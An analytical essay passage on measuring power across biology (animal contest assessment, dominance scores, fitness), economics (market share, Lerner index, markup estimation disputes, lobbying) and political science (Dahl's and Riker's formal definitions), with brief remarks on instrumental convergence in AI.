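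Many biologists measure body size or weapons. *Resource Holding Potential* (Allen and Krofel, 2018) defines RHP as the bodily traits that affect an animal's ability to win. This comes close to Morriss's vehicle fallacy, since large antlers help a stag only if it has the strength and skill to use them. Parker's definition of RHP as absolute fighting ability avoids this problem, but fighting ability is harder to measure.

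### Does the loser know it is weaker?

Most fights end because one animal gives up. Under mutual assessment, it gives up after judging that its rival is stronger. Under self-assessment, it knows nothing about its rival's strength and fights until it reaches its own limit of exhaustion or injury. These are different kinds of influence. A stag that retreats from a larger stag is responding to what the other could do. If a self-assessing animal's rival cannot injure it or tire it faster, it will leave at the same moment whichever stronger rival it faces, so the winner determines what the loser gets, by outlasting it, but not when the loser leaves.

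In many species, fights between unevenly matched animals are short, but this doesn't show that the animals assess each other's strength. For years researchers took it as a sign of such mutual assessment, because a big difference in strength should be easy to notice. Taylor and Elwood (2003), in *The mismeasure of animal contests*, showed that self-assessment can produce the same pattern. If animals have strengths from 1 to 10 and each gives up after that many minutes, a 9 and a 10 will fight for nine minutes, and a 2 and a 10 will fight for two. The second fight is shorter only because its loser is weaker.

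Taylor and Elwood suggested looking at the loser and the winner separately. If animals compare themselves, a stronger loser should prolong a fight and a stronger winner should shorten it. But Briffa and Elwood (2009), in *Difficulties remain in distinguishing between mutual and self-assessment in animal contests*, pointed out that this evidence is ambiguous too. A stronger winner may inflict more damage, so that the loser reaches its own limit sooner without having judged its opponent at all. They set out what three models predict:

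| Model | Why the loser leaves | A stronger loser makes the fight | A stronger winner makes the fight | Intensity within each phase of the fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential assessment | It learns that its rival is stronger | Longer | Shorter | Steady |
| Energetic war of attrition | Its own exertions reach its limit | Longer | Longer | Steady, rising or falling |
| Cumulative assessment | Exertion and damage from the rival reach its limit | Longer | Shorter | Steady, rising or falling |

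In a war of attrition, fights last longer when the winner is stronger, because a strong winner may have met a strong loser. The length of fights can't separate sequential from cumulative assessment, so researchers also have to record how the animals fight. In fallow deer, for instance, head-on clashes become less frequent as a fight goes on, which fits self-assessment.

Scientific American's *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?* describes male orb-weaving spiders that stop grappling and stretch out their long front legs, as if to compare them, but the winner's size had no effect on how long they fought. *All by myself* (2019), a meta-analysis of animal contests, found that fights between randomly paired rivals last longer when the loser has higher RHP, with no pattern for winners. That favours self-assessment, although in most species behaviour during fights conflicted with at least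 one assumption of the self-assessment models. Chapin, Peixoto and Briffa, in *Further mismeasures of animal contests*, place mutual assessment in the middle of a spectrum from judging only oneself to judging only the opponent. Animals can move along this spectrum, even within one fight.

### Dominance scores

To rank the members of a group, observers record who wins each quarrel or who signals submission to whom. The simplest score is the share of encounters an animal wins, but it depends heavily on whom the animal meets. Suppose A wins three of its four encounters with B and all four with C, while B wins all 36 of its encounters with C. A has then won 7 of 8 encounters, or 87.5 per cent, and B has won 37 of 40, or 92.5 per cent. B has the higher share, although A usually beats it, because most of B's encounters were with C.

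David's score, named after the statistician Herbert David, corrects for this. It first adds up the proportion of encounters each animal won against each rival, so 36 easy wins against one rival count no more than a single win. A's total is 0.75 + 1 = 1.75, B's is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 and C's is 0. A second total gives extra credit for beating successful rivals by multiplying each proportion by the rival's first total. This gives A 0.75 × 1.25 = 0.94 and B 0.25 × 1.75 = 0.44. The score then subtracts the same two totals for losses. A ends with 2.25, B with 0.75 and C with −3, so A ranks first.

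Other researchers use Elo ratings, which come from chess. Both animals might start with 1,000 points, and in one common version the winner of their first encounter takes 50 from the loser. If the same animal wins again, it takes only 36 because it was the favourite, but if it loses, it gives up 64. A gap of 100 points means the higher-rated animal has a 64 per cent chance of winning, so Elo ratings carry more information than a simple ranking. But the ratings are relative to the animals that meet, so the top baboon in a weak troop may have the same rating as the top baboon in a strong one.

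High rank does not require high RHP either. In baboons, macaques and spotted hyenas, a mother's relatives support her daughter in quarrels, and the daughter usually ranks just below her mother. A small juvenile can therefore make a much larger adult give way.

### Leverage

An animal can get its way without force or allies if it controls something that another animal wants and cannot seize. The anthropologist Rebecca Lewis calls this power "leverage". An unfertilised egg is the main example. Males of some species can coerce females, so the biologist Élise Huchard overstates the point when she says in BBC Science Focus' *Alpha males are the exception, not the rule, bold new study claims*, "If a female doesn't want to mate, the male can't do anything about it." Male sifakas, a kind of lemur, are more submissive towards females that have successfully raised an infant, perhaps because a proven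 mother's egg is worth more to them.

Leverage, unlike fighting ability, depends on scarcity. In *Evolutionary Patterns of Intersexual Power*, Lewis, Kirk and Gosselin-Ildari (2023) tested both kinds of power across primate species. Males tended to have more power where they were larger and had longer canine teeth than females. According to UT Austin's *Male Power Over Females Is Not the Default Social Dynamic in Primates* (2024), females may gain power where too few of them are available to meet male demand for mates, particularly if the sexes are similar in size. A female could therefore lose leverage when other females became fertile, even if nothing about her had changed.

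The choice of measure also affects how common male power appears to be. Mongabay's *Male dominance isn't the default in primate societies, new study shows* (2024) reports that Lewis and colleagues classed 58 per cent of species as having male-biased power. A later study by Huchard and others used records of aggression between males and females in 253 populations of 121 primate species. According to the Max Planck Society's *Beyond the alpha male*, that study found that neither sex clearly dominates in most species. Males won more than 90 per cent of contests with females in only 17 per cent of the populations. Both findings can be true if one sex often has an advantage well short of control.

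Neither count cleanly separates leverage from force. If a male sifaka signals submission because he wants to mate, an observer enters it in the same table as a signal made out of fear, and the female's dominance score rises. The score correctly shows that he gave way, but not why, or whether she could make him give way over something other than mating.

### Do winners leave more offspring?

High-ranking animals often have more young, but not reliably, which suggests that rank and fitness are different properties. Wroblewski and colleagues (2009), in *Male dominance rank and reproductive success in chimpanzees*, used genetic tests to identify the fathers of 34 offspring born over 22 years at Gombe in Tanzania. They compared the results with the priority-of-access model, in which the top male mates when one female is fertile, the top two mate when two are fertile, and so on. The model was broadly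 right, but low-ranking males fathered more offspring than it predicted. Some mated with young females that other males found less attractive, and some led a female away from the group to mate.

The link between status and reproductive success is much weaker in people than in other primates. Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, combined 288 published associations between men's status and measures of their reproductive success. Status could mean physical strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence. The average correlation was 0.19, against 0.80 for other primates. Squaring these figures shows that a straight-line relation with status accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in reproductive success in people and 64 per cent in other primates. So a researcher could use rank as a rough stand-in for reproductive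 success in many monkeys, but hardly at all in humans.

High rank can have reproductive disadvantages. In *Reproductive constraints on aggressive competition in female baboons*, Packer and colleagues (1995) found that high-ranking female baboons at Gombe had shorter gaps between births and lost fewer infants, but also had more miscarriages.

Among the side-blotched lizards of California, no type of male prevails over both of the others. Sinervo and Lively (1996), in *The rock-paper-scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*, followed three types over six years. Orange-throated males are aggressive and hold large territories with several females. Blue-throated males hold smaller territories and guard their mates closely. Yellow-throated males hold no territory, but they look like females and slip into the territories of orange males to mate. Orange males outbreed blue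 ones, whose territories they can take over. Yellow males outbreed orange ones, which have too many females to watch, and blue males outbreed yellow ones by staying close to their mates. Each type became common, then declined as the type that outbreeds it spread.

The yellow males do well against the orange males because the orange males have won so much territory. The lizards also violate Wagner's multiplication rule, under which yellow should gain on blue even faster if orange gains on blue and yellow gains on orange. Instead, yellow loses to blue. No single number can represent a type's fitness, because a male's prospects depend on which other types are common.

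### Is fitness a kind of power?

Unlike most candidates for a general measure of power, fitness applies to organisms with almost nothing in common. A cactus may owe its fitness to storing water, and a tapeworm to the hooks that hold it in place. Philosophers say that fitness is multiply realizable, meaning that many different physical features can give organisms the same fitness. Many add, following Alexander Rosenberg, that it supervenes on the physical facts, meaning that two organisms cannot differ in fitness unless their bodies or surroundings also differ. Sober (2001), in *Two Faces of Fitness*, describes fitness as both an ecological descriptor and a mathematical predictor. The ecological description varies widely among organisms, but the predictor has much the same role for all of them, as the number a biologist enters into a model of selection.

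An alternative is to define fitness by how well an organism solves the "design problems" in its environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are as many of these problems as there are environmental features that affect survival, probably too many to count, and that the definition gives no way even to rank organisms. Defining fitness by reproduction avoids this difficulty because all the solutions contribute to one result, the production of descendants. Biologists can therefore score a cactus and a tapeworm on the same scale, and the two can have the same fitness.

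Power in the sense that matters for instrumental convergence has no such single result. It is supposed to help an agent whatever the agent wants. A mule can carry heavy loads, kick a horse away from the hay and outlive most horses, and if it had goals these abilities would serve many of them. Its fitness is almost always zero, because mules are nearly all sterile. An organism can also gain fitness by losing abilities, as many parasites have by shedding organs that their hosts' bodies make unnecessary. Fitness is therefore better understood as success at one task than as a general ability to succeed. (Some ecologists take power in the physicist's sense of energy per unit time, which is a separate proposal.)

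RHP and leverage are closer to power as Bales and Carlsmith use the word. Both are abilities that an animal may leave unused, and food won in a fight can help the animal do more than breed. Both are also forms of power-over, since they change what another animal does or gets. But each covers only narrow kinds of conflict. For example, a female with great leverage over males at mating time may have none over another female who wants the same fruit.

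This matters for Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour AI agents that gain power. Selection favours fitter variants almost by definition, but it favours stronger or more controlling ones only where strength and control lead to more copies. Whether they do depends on the competition; where orange-throated lizards are common, for example, selection favours males that cannot hold territory.

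## What do economists measure when a firm is called powerful?

Market power is a firm's ability to keep its price above marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Like an animal's fighting ability, it is hard to observe directly, so economists have often judged it by a firm's size. But size is a reliable guide to market power only under particular assumptions about how firms compete. People who call a company powerful may also mean that it can influence governments, but the best records of this show only how much companies spend trying to do so.

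### Size and price

A firm's market share is its percentage of all sales in a market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures how concentrated a market is by adding up the squares of every firm's share. If three bakeries supply a town, with shares of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400. Ten equal bakeries would give 1,000, and a single bakery would give 10,000. Both measures depend on how the economist defines the market. A company with 40 per cent of oat milk sales might have 1 per cent of all milk sales.

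The Lerner index, named after the economist Abba Lerner, uses price instead of size:

Lerner index = (price − marginal cost) / price

A loaf priced at £2.00 with a marginal cost of £1.60 has a Lerner index of 0.20. Many studies instead report the markup, which is price divided by marginal cost, or 1.25 for this loaf. The Lerner index equals 1 − 1/markup, so the two measures rank firms in the same order.

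Neither of them measures profit. The bakery also has to pay for rent and ovens, and if these bring the average cost of a loaf up to £2.00, it only breaks even. In *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups*, Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) give a general formula for profit as a share of revenue, 1 − (average cost / marginal cost) / markup. For this bakery that is 1 − 1.25/1.25 = 0. The bakery affects what its customers pay, which is a form of power-over, but it has no surplus to spend on anything else.

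### When market share determines the Lerner index

An equation connects market share to the Lerner index in a model that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Several firms sell an identical product. Each decides how much to make, and the price settles at the level at which customers buy the total. When firm *i* sells one more unit it receives the price *P*, but the extra output also lowers the price of the *q*ᵢ units it was already selling. Its profit is greatest when the net gain from one more unit equals its marginal cost *c*ᵢ:

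*P* + *q*ᵢ(d*P*/d*Q*) = *c*ᵢ

where *Q* is the output of all the firms together. Rearranging this and dividing by *P* gives

(*P* − *c*ᵢ)/*P* = (*q*ᵢ/*Q*) × [−(*Q*/*P*)(d*P*/d*Q*)] = *s*ᵢ/*e*

Here *s*ᵢ is the firm's market share and *e* is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which total purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent.

If the elasticity is 2, the bakery with a 40 per cent share has a Lerner index of 0.40/2 = 0.20, and the other two have 0.15 each. At £2.00 a loaf, marginal cost must be £1.60 for the largest bakery and £1.70 for the other two, so the largest bakery has a bigger share because it bakes more cheaply. The average of the three indexes, weighted by share, is 0.17, which equals the HHI divided by the elasticity (0.34/2) when shares are written as fractions instead of percentages. In Cournot's model, then, concentration is also exactly related to market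 power.

Now suppose the bakeries have identical costs and compete by setting prices, as in Joseph Bertrand's 1883 model. Customers buy the cheapest loaf, so a bakery that charged more than marginal cost would lose all of them to a rival that charged a penny less. The price therefore falls to marginal cost. Customers then have no reason to prefer one bakery to another, and they might happen to split 40, 30 and 30. The shares and the HHI would be the same as before, but every Lerner index would be 0, so the shares alone can't show which kind of competition a town has.

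A firm can also have market power with hardly any market share. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Markup Estimation* (De Ridder, Grassi and Morzenti, 2025) simulates an economy in which rival products differ somewhat. A firm with a negligible share there has a Lerner index of 1/*ε*, where *ε* measures how readily customers switch between similar products. If *ε* is 5, the index is 0.20, the same as for the bakery with 40 per cent of its town's sales.

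In this simulated economy, firms compete as in Cournot's model, so their markups rise with their market shares. After allowing for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all of them, De Ridder and colleagues found that markups accounted for 99.6 per cent of the remaining variation in market share. When they repeated the analysis with estimated markups for real French manufacturers, the figure was 0.5 per cent. Errors in the estimates and poorly defined markets may explain part of the gap. Even so, an economist who saw a French manufacturer's market share grow could have inferred very little about whether its estimated markup was growing.

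### Estimating a markup without knowing marginal cost

Company accounts record revenue and spending but not marginal cost. In the 1980s the economist Robert Hall showed how to infer markups anyway, by what economists now call the production approach. Take a bakery with a revenue of £1,000 a week that spends £500 on ingredients. Suppose that 1 per cent more ingredients, costing £5, would let it make 0.6 per cent more bread, worth £6 at the current price. Bread worth £6 then costs £5 to make at the margin, so the markup is 6/5 = 1.2. In general,

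markup = output elasticity / revenue share

The output elasticity is the percentage rise in output from using 1 per cent more of an input, here 0.6. The revenue share is spending on that input divided by revenue, here 0.5. The formula holds if the firm minimises its costs, can freely change how much of the input it uses, and cannot affect the input's price.

The revenue share is in the firm's accounts, but economists estimate the output elasticity by comparing many firms. Fernald and colleagues describe the markup they calculate from these as a residual, because any error in the elasticity or the share ends up in it. Perrin, by contrast, could check the radius of his grains separately.

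One such error would mix a firm's power over its customers with its power over its workers. Suppose a factory is the only large employer in its area, and must raise everyone's wages by 0.25 per cent to attract 1 per cent more labour. Hiring another worker then costs it 25 per cent more than that worker's wage. If the factory's true markup is 1.2, an economist who estimates it using labour as the input and ignores this extra cost will get 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5. This estimate combines both kinds of power, so it lacks discriminant validity as a measure of market power over customers.

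Economists who study one industry at a time usually start from demand instead. They use sales records to estimate how much a product's sales fall when its price rises, and they assume that firms choose the most profitable prices given their rivals' prices. Under that assumption, a single-product firm that would lose 5 per cent of its sales after a 1 per cent price rise has a Lerner index of 1/5. This method needs detailed data and a model of competition for each industry, whereas the production approach can cover a whole economy.

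### Have American markups risen?

In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger applied the production approach to the accounts of American companies. They found that the average markup rose from 21 per cent above marginal cost in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016, equivalent to a rise in the Lerner index from 0.17 to 0.38. The median markup did not change. The average rose because the highest markups increased and sales shifted towards firms with high markups.

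The sales-weighted average markup can rise even if no firm raises its own markup, because sales can shift toward firms with higher markups. If two firms with markups of 1.1 and 1.6 have equal sales, the average is 1.35. If the second firm's share of sales rises to 80 per cent, the average becomes 1.50. A rising average may therefore show only that firms that already had market power are growing, not that firms are gaining more of it.

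The finding influenced research and policy, and economists still dispute it. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications: Comment*, found that the original code left out 27 per cent of the available observations, a restriction not described in the article. The code dropped companies that had not reported their capital or their overheads separately. Those without separate overhead figures tended to have lower estimated markups, and the gap widened over time. With the dropped observations restored, the average markup still reached a similar level in 2016, but almost all of the increase came from finance and insurance.

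Much of that rise in markups was an accounting effect. The database counts the interest that lenders receive as revenue but usually doesn't count the interest they pay as a direct cost. The estimated markup of the mortgage company Fannie Mae therefore rose from 267 per cent to 2,130 per cent in five years. Without finance and insurance, the average markup rose only from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35, and markups within firms fell on average. De Loecker and colleagues replied that outliers among drug companies had produced these results. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole drug industry, and the results hardly changed.

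Other critics accept the data but question the method. Fernald and colleagues collected studies that changed one decision at a time and compared the resulting estimates, using the same or similar data. The American comparisons below come, in order, from Devesh Raval, James Traina, Lucia Foster and colleagues, and Mert Demirer.

| Decision | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Input, manufacturing, 1970–2010 | Labour: markups rise by about 90% | Materials: markups fall by about 50% |
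| Costs included, listed companies, 1950–2016 | Direct costs: 1.19 to 1.45 | Direct costs and overheads: 1.15 to 1.17 |
| Grouping of industries, manufacturing, 1977–2012 | Broad: 1.35 to 1.48 | Narrow: 1.25 to 1.25 |
| Technology, manufacturing, 1961–2018 | Affects all inputs alike: 1.30 to 1.50 | May favour labour: 1.25 to 1.30 |

If the assumptions of the production approach held, labour and materials would give the same markup. A broad industry group may combine firms with quite different production methods, and an economist who assigns them all one output elasticity will mistake some of the differences in technology for differences in market power. Fernald and colleagues estimate that output elasticities explain only about 4 per cent of the variation in revenue shares in De Loecker and colleagues' main specification; the method attributes the rest to markups.

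The estimates are also suspiciously high. Goods pass through several firms before they reach a customer, and each firm adds its own markup. Fernald and colleagues use a standard conversion to calculate that, if purchases from other firms take up half of revenue, an average markup of 1.6 at each firm would amount to about 4 across the whole economy. They agree with the economist Susanto Basu that such a high markup has implausible consequences, such as a negative return on capital.

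De Loecker and Eeckhout, in *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, maintain that markups have risen, largely because sales have shifted and firms spend a smaller part of their revenue on variable inputs. They say that output elasticities have not risen. Baker and Scott Morton, writing in ProMarket, defend the broader conclusion that market power has grown. They point out that several very different methods, each with its own weaknesses, support it. Cartwright reads Perrin as arguing in a similar way, that thirteen artefacts would be unlikely to match. But the argument is much weaker when the methods agree only that something went up, and when some of them may measure different things, since concentration or profits can rise while markups stay the same.

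Comparing the production approach with estimates from demand is a better test, since both are supposed to give price divided by marginal cost. Fernald and colleagues report mixed results. For American cars between 1980 and 2018, estimates from demand showed markups falling, while production estimates showed them rising. For beer, the two methods gave similar averages, at least in some years and specifications. A study of more than 100 types of consumer products found that markups rose between 2006 and 2019, though not by the same amount as in De Loecker and colleagues' estimates.

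The evidence that sales moved towards firms with high markups is fairly strong, because Benkard and colleagues also found this shift in the full data. A large rise in market power across the whole economy now looks doubtful. Even where markups did rise, technology may be the cause. In Network Law Review's *Rising Market Power*, Nathan Miller surveys studies that follow single industries for decades and concludes that technological advances caused most of the change in those industries.

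### How closely do estimates follow true markups?

Most company accounts give revenue but not the quantity sold. *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic* (Bond, Hashemi and colleagues, 2021) shows that a markup calculated from revenue alone contains no information about market power if firms charge their most profitable prices. If the bakery with the markup of 1.2 is charging its most profitable price, it must lower that price by 0.1 per cent to sell 0.6 per cent more bread, so its revenue rises by only 0.5 per cent. An economist who uses this figure in place of the output elasticity will calculate a markup of 0.5/0.5 = 1. The result is also 1 for every other firm that charges its most profitable price, whatever its true markup.

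De Ridder and colleagues reply that the usual statistical methods do not produce exactly this error. The methods may estimate output elasticities too high or too low, but the error will be roughly the same for firms with similar technology. If every elasticity is 20 per cent too low, true markups of 1.50 and 1.25 will appear as 1.20 and 1.00. Both levels are wrong, but the first firm's markup is still 20 per cent higher than the second's. In their simulations, where the true markups are known, markups estimated from revenue had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones.

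They then turned to French manufacturers between 2009 and 2019, for which they had prices and quantities as well as revenue. Within industries, the average correlation between markups estimated from revenue and from quantities was about 0.6, and for year-to-year changes it was 0.80. But the average markup was 1.08 when estimated from revenue and 1.45 when estimated from quantities. When they pooled all the industries, the correlation fell to 0.34. Fernald and colleagues cite a similar figure, 0.3, from De Ridder and colleagues' 2024 draft and treat it as a reason for caution. The within-industry correlation is the fairer test of a method that assumes shared technology, but the pooled correlation is the relevant one for comparing firms in different industries, such as a steelmaker and a bakery.

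These French correlations compare one markup estimate with another, not with the true markup. Both estimates also divide by the same revenue share, so they are not fully independent, just as Perrin's four values from radioactivity were not.

Mengano (2025), in *Markup Dynamics Revisited*, compared markup estimates from the production approach with a survey that had asked European manufacturers whether their margins rose between 2007 and 2008, as the financial crisis began. Only 11 per cent said yes, but the estimates implied that markups had risen at about 53 per cent of the firms. Mengano concludes that for 54 per cent of firms, the estimated change was the opposite of what the firm had reported.

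That figure probably overstates the errors. Mengano groups firms whose margins stayed the same with those whose margins fell. Mengano also assumes that when the difference between price and marginal cost falls, their ratio, the markup, falls too. This isn't always true when costs are falling. If a product's price drops from £10 to £8 and its marginal cost from £5 to £3.90, the difference shrinks from £5 to £4.10 but the markup rises from 2 to 2.05. The results for Britain matched the survey closely once Mengano let output elasticities vary, which suggests that the method works better in some countries than in others.

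Economists can do without data on quantities if they assume a form of competition, an assumption Hall's method was designed to avoid. *Identification and Estimation of Production Function and Consumer Demand Function* (2026) shows that revenue data alone can identify both production and demand under monopolistic competition, in which many firms sell slightly different products.

### Lobbying, donations and policy

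American firms have to disclose much of what they spend on politics. Lobbying money mostly pays for attempts to influence particular administrations and committees, while political action committees (PACs) give money to help candidates or parties win elections. Business appears more powerful in lobbying records than in PAC records. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) report in *Political Power and Market Power* that businesses accounted for 87 per cent of American lobbying spending in 2019, but only 36 per cent of PAC contributions in the 2017/18 election cycle.

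Both records show inputs, and a firm can spend a lot without getting what it wants, or spend little and get it. Cowgill and colleagues use a model in which a regulator loses *wR*²/2 by moving a policy a distance *R* from the one it prefers. If only one firm is lobbying, it has to pay the regulator at least enough to cover this loss. Moving the policy by 1 unit therefore takes a payment of at least 2 if *w* is 4, but only 0.5 if *w* is 1. The firm can get the same result for a quarter of the money in the second case because the regulator minds the change less. Treating the larger payment as greater influence would repeat the vehicle fallacy.

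Policy outcomes, such as tariffs and subsidies, are closer to what people mean by influence. Studies cited by Cowgill and colleagues found that politically connected firms were more likely to receive government assistance and to avoid enforcement. But a government may help a firm for its own reasons. To credit the firm with power in the political scientist Robert Dahl's sense, a researcher would have to show that the government would have acted differently without the firm's influence.

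Cowgill and colleagues tested the American lawyer Louis Brandeis's 1914 suggestion that firms with market power will try to gain political power too. Their explanation starts from Cournot's model. Suppose that customers would pay £11 for the first unit, that each further unit lowers the price by £1, and that each unit costs £1 to make. Two competing firms would make a joint profit of £22.22, and a single merged firm would make £25. A tariff on foreign rivals that raised what customers would pay for each unit by £1 would add £4.67 to the pair's joint profit but £5.25 to the merged firm's. Competition between the two firms passes some of the tariff's value on to customers, so merging gives them a stronger reason to lobby.

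The study matched mergers between 1999 and 2017 with federal records of lobbying and PAC contributions. It treated merging companies as one unit both before and after the merger, so that combining their budgets would not look like an increase in spending. One analysis followed spending before and after each merger. The other used economy-wide waves of mergers, which affect some kinds of company more than others.

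In both analyses, lobbying spending rose after a merger by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or about 15 to 35 per cent of what merging firms typically spent. The chance that a company would set up its first in-house lobbying operation rose by 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points. PAC contributions rose by $4,000 to $10,000, but this result was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis.

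These results concern spending, so they don't show that merged firms got more of what they wanted. A merger also makes a company bigger, and spending rose more for bigger companies, so size may explain some of the increase. Mergers within one industry had a stronger effect than others, as expected if market power mattered. But a 2023 study by McCarty and Shahshahani found no strong relationship between the concentration of an industry and the concentration of its lobbying.

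Favourable laws would help almost any firm, yet only 8 per cent of the companies were lobbying at the start of the period. Some of the others relied on trade associations, and for many, lobbying would probably have cost more than it was likely to return. This fits Bostrom's condition on instrumental convergence, that agents may not pursue a resource that is too costly to acquire.

### Do these measures rank firms alike?

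Suppose a supermarket has 40 per cent of the grocery sales in its region but a Lerner index of only 0.05, because customers would leave if it charged more. A small drug company has 1 per cent of all medicine sales, but it sells one patented drug at ten times marginal cost, which gives it a Lerner index of 0.90. The supermarket has the larger market share, but the drug company has more market power. If the drug company spends all its revenue on research, the supermarket may also be more profitable. Political spending would probably depend more on size than on markup, since larger firms tend to lobby more.

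Measures of power also disagree for real firms, even when they are two versions of the same measure. Raval found that in each of five countries, manufacturers with high markups according to their labour costs tended to have low markups according to their materials costs. In Spain, exporters appear to charge higher markups than other firms if economists calculate them from labour costs, and lower markups if they use materials costs. Among the French manufacturers, though, higher markups went with higher profits and, very weakly, with larger market shares. This is modest evidence that markups and profits measure the same thing, and almost no evidence that markups and market share do.

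### Whose power is it?

Formal versions of power-to assign an agent one goal at a time, and economists do something similar when they assume that a firm maximizes profit. This assumption also lets them treat the Lerner index as a measure of a firm's ability to charge more than marginal cost. Suppose a town's only water company is owned by its customers, who have told its managers to charge marginal cost. Its Lerner index is 0, although it could double its prices. The index measures how much market power a firm uses, which is the same as how much it has only if the firm charges the price that maximizes its profit.

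Many firms have no single goal of this kind. Managers may want growth while shareholders want dividends, and a union may bargain with both over wages. Fernald and colleagues note that when firms set wages by bargaining, a shift in the workers' bargaining position can change the estimated markup even if the true markup stays the same.

Political spending may also reflect the goals of someone outside the firm. Cowgill and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Marianne Bertrand and others, which found that after an investor with its own PAC bought a large stake in a firm, the firm's PAC became twice as likely to give to a politician whom the investor's PAC supported. A researcher who recorded those donations as the firm's political influence might be measuring the investor's influence instead.

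## Do the formal definitions of political power agree with one another?

Between the 1940s and the 1970s, political scientists, mathematicians and a few others tried to define power exactly enough to calculate it. Their definitions often give different numbers for the same person in the same vote. Some of them still rank people in the same order, and some differ only in scale, so how much they disagree depends on what a researcher wants to compare.

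### A change in probability

A man who stands on a street corner and "commands" every driver to keep to the right has no power over the traffic, although every driver does as he says. A police officer who turns cars that were going straight on does have power over them, because the drivers would otherwise have done something else. In 1957 Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, turned this idea into a measure, which he called *M*:

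*M* = P(B does *x*, given that A does *w*) − P(B does *x*, given that A does not do *w*)

Suppose Dahl's student Jones has a 0.01 chance of reading a book over the holidays. A polite request from Dahl doesn't change that chance, so *M* is 0. A threat to fail Jones raises it to 0.99, so *M* is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Dahl calls his right to fail students the base of this power and the threat its means. A researcher who measured the base instead of *M* would commit the vehicle fallacy, because the same right gives Dahl no power over a student who has already decided to drop out.

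*M* can also be negative. Dahl imagines a son who would otherwise stay at home but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. A father who knew this could still get his way by asking for the opposite of what he wanted.

*M* is a measure of power-over, and records of corporate lobbying do not contain enough information to calculate it.

### The lecturer and the parking police

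*M* covers one kind of act and one kind of response. To compare two people's power more generally, a researcher also has to consider how many people each can influence and each one's scope, the range of things they can get people to do. Dahl could almost always get ten students who would rather have left for New York to come to an exam on a Friday afternoon. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl thought nobody could say whether he or the police had more power, because there is no valid way to combine scope, numbers and changes in probability on a single scale.

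One could multiply the number of people by the change in probability. If 40 students parked there and all of them would otherwise have overstayed, the police would score 40 × 0.5 = 20 and Dahl 10 × 1 = 10. But this gives equal weight to sitting an exam and moving a car. If an exam counted three times as much, Dahl would score 30 to the police's 20.

Comparing the scope of two people's power is easy only when one can get every response that the other can, and more. This rule gives a partial order, which leaves many pairs unranked. For example, it does not rank a father who can make his son bathe and brush his teeth against a neighbour whose son brings him breakfast in bed. Dahl concluded that researchers have to decide which people and responses to treat as comparable, and that the decision should depend on the purpose of the study. Perrin did not have to make this choice because all his results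 were in one unit.

Even within one institution, an overall ranking of power can hide large differences between policy fields. With James March and D. Nasatir, Dahl rated 34 American senators on their influence over foreign policy and over tax and economic policy between 1946 and 1954. They counted one senator as more powerful than another if the Senate passed more of the bills that the first favoured and the second opposed than of the bills that the second favoured and the first opposed. They then sorted the senators into high, medium and low groups in each field. Only 8 of the 34 were in the same group for both fields, and 10 were high in one and low in the other.

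Another weakness of the ratings was that they relied on how senators voted, because the researchers had no systematic record of what senators did before a vote. A senator who always correctly guessed the majority's decision and voted with it would have ranked highest without influencing anyone, which Dahl called the problem of the chameleon.

He ended the article with an argument between two imaginary theorists. The "operationalist" says that the data *M* requires will almost never exist, so researchers will use various substitutes that are not strictly comparable. In the operationalist's view, it would be more honest to stop talking about power and label the substitutes "Power 1", "Power 2" and so on. The "conceptual" theorist replies that *M* is still useful as a standard for judging the substitutes. This reply works for the Senate study, where we can use *M* to explain what is wrong with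 the chameleon's score. But it assumes that *M* is the right standard, and other theorists had proposed different ones.

### Riker's comparison

Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, compared five formal definitions from the previous decade.

| Proposed by | What power is |
|---|---|
| Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik | The chance of casting the vote that completes a majority |
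| James March | The ability to narrow the range of possible outcomes |
| Robert Dahl | The change in the probability that another person does something |
| Dorwin Cartwright | The greatest net force, after resistance, that one person can exert on another |
| Georg Karlsson | The gap between the best and worst rewards that one person can leave another with |

Riker thought Dahl's and Cartwright's definitions might be equivalent after some changes in vocabulary. He found no way to equate the others, which left at least four distinct meanings. The same change can increase a person's power under one definition and reduce it under another. For example, a person who gains the ability to punish everyone else has more power by Karlsson's definition, but may have less by March's if the others form an alliance in response.

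His clearest example has three people who have equal chances to affect an outcome and no chance to affect each other. A secret ballot with majority rule would fit. The three can join the "yes" side one at a time in six possible orders, and a person's Shapley-Shubik index is the fraction of those orders in which that person completes the majority. The second to join always completes it, and each person is second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of 2/6, or 1/3. By Dahl's definition, each has a power of 0 over the others, because nobody's vote changes anyone else's.

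Riker traced this difference to two ideas of causation. Some theorists look for a recipe, something A can do to make B act. Others want a full explanation of the outcome. Since there is always some outcome to explain, power over outcomes cannot disappear from a group as power over people can. Riker's first impulse was to banish the word "power", but he recommended instead that theorists define it by outcomes and make clear which idea of cause they are using.

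Part of the disagreement disappears if the definitions measure power over the same thing. Dahl allowed a group to be the respondent, as the Senate was in his study. Suppose the respondent is the three-person committee, and two of its members vote by tossing coins. A proposal passes with probability 3/4 if the third member votes for it and 1/4 if that member votes against it, a difference of 0.5. So Dahl's approach gives each member no power over the others but a good deal over the committee, though the figure is still 0.5 rather than 1/3.

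### Calculating voting power

A person's share of the votes is a poor guide to their influence, much as a firm's market share is a poor guide to its markup. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, describes a council where three people hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes. Any two make a majority, so all three have the same power.

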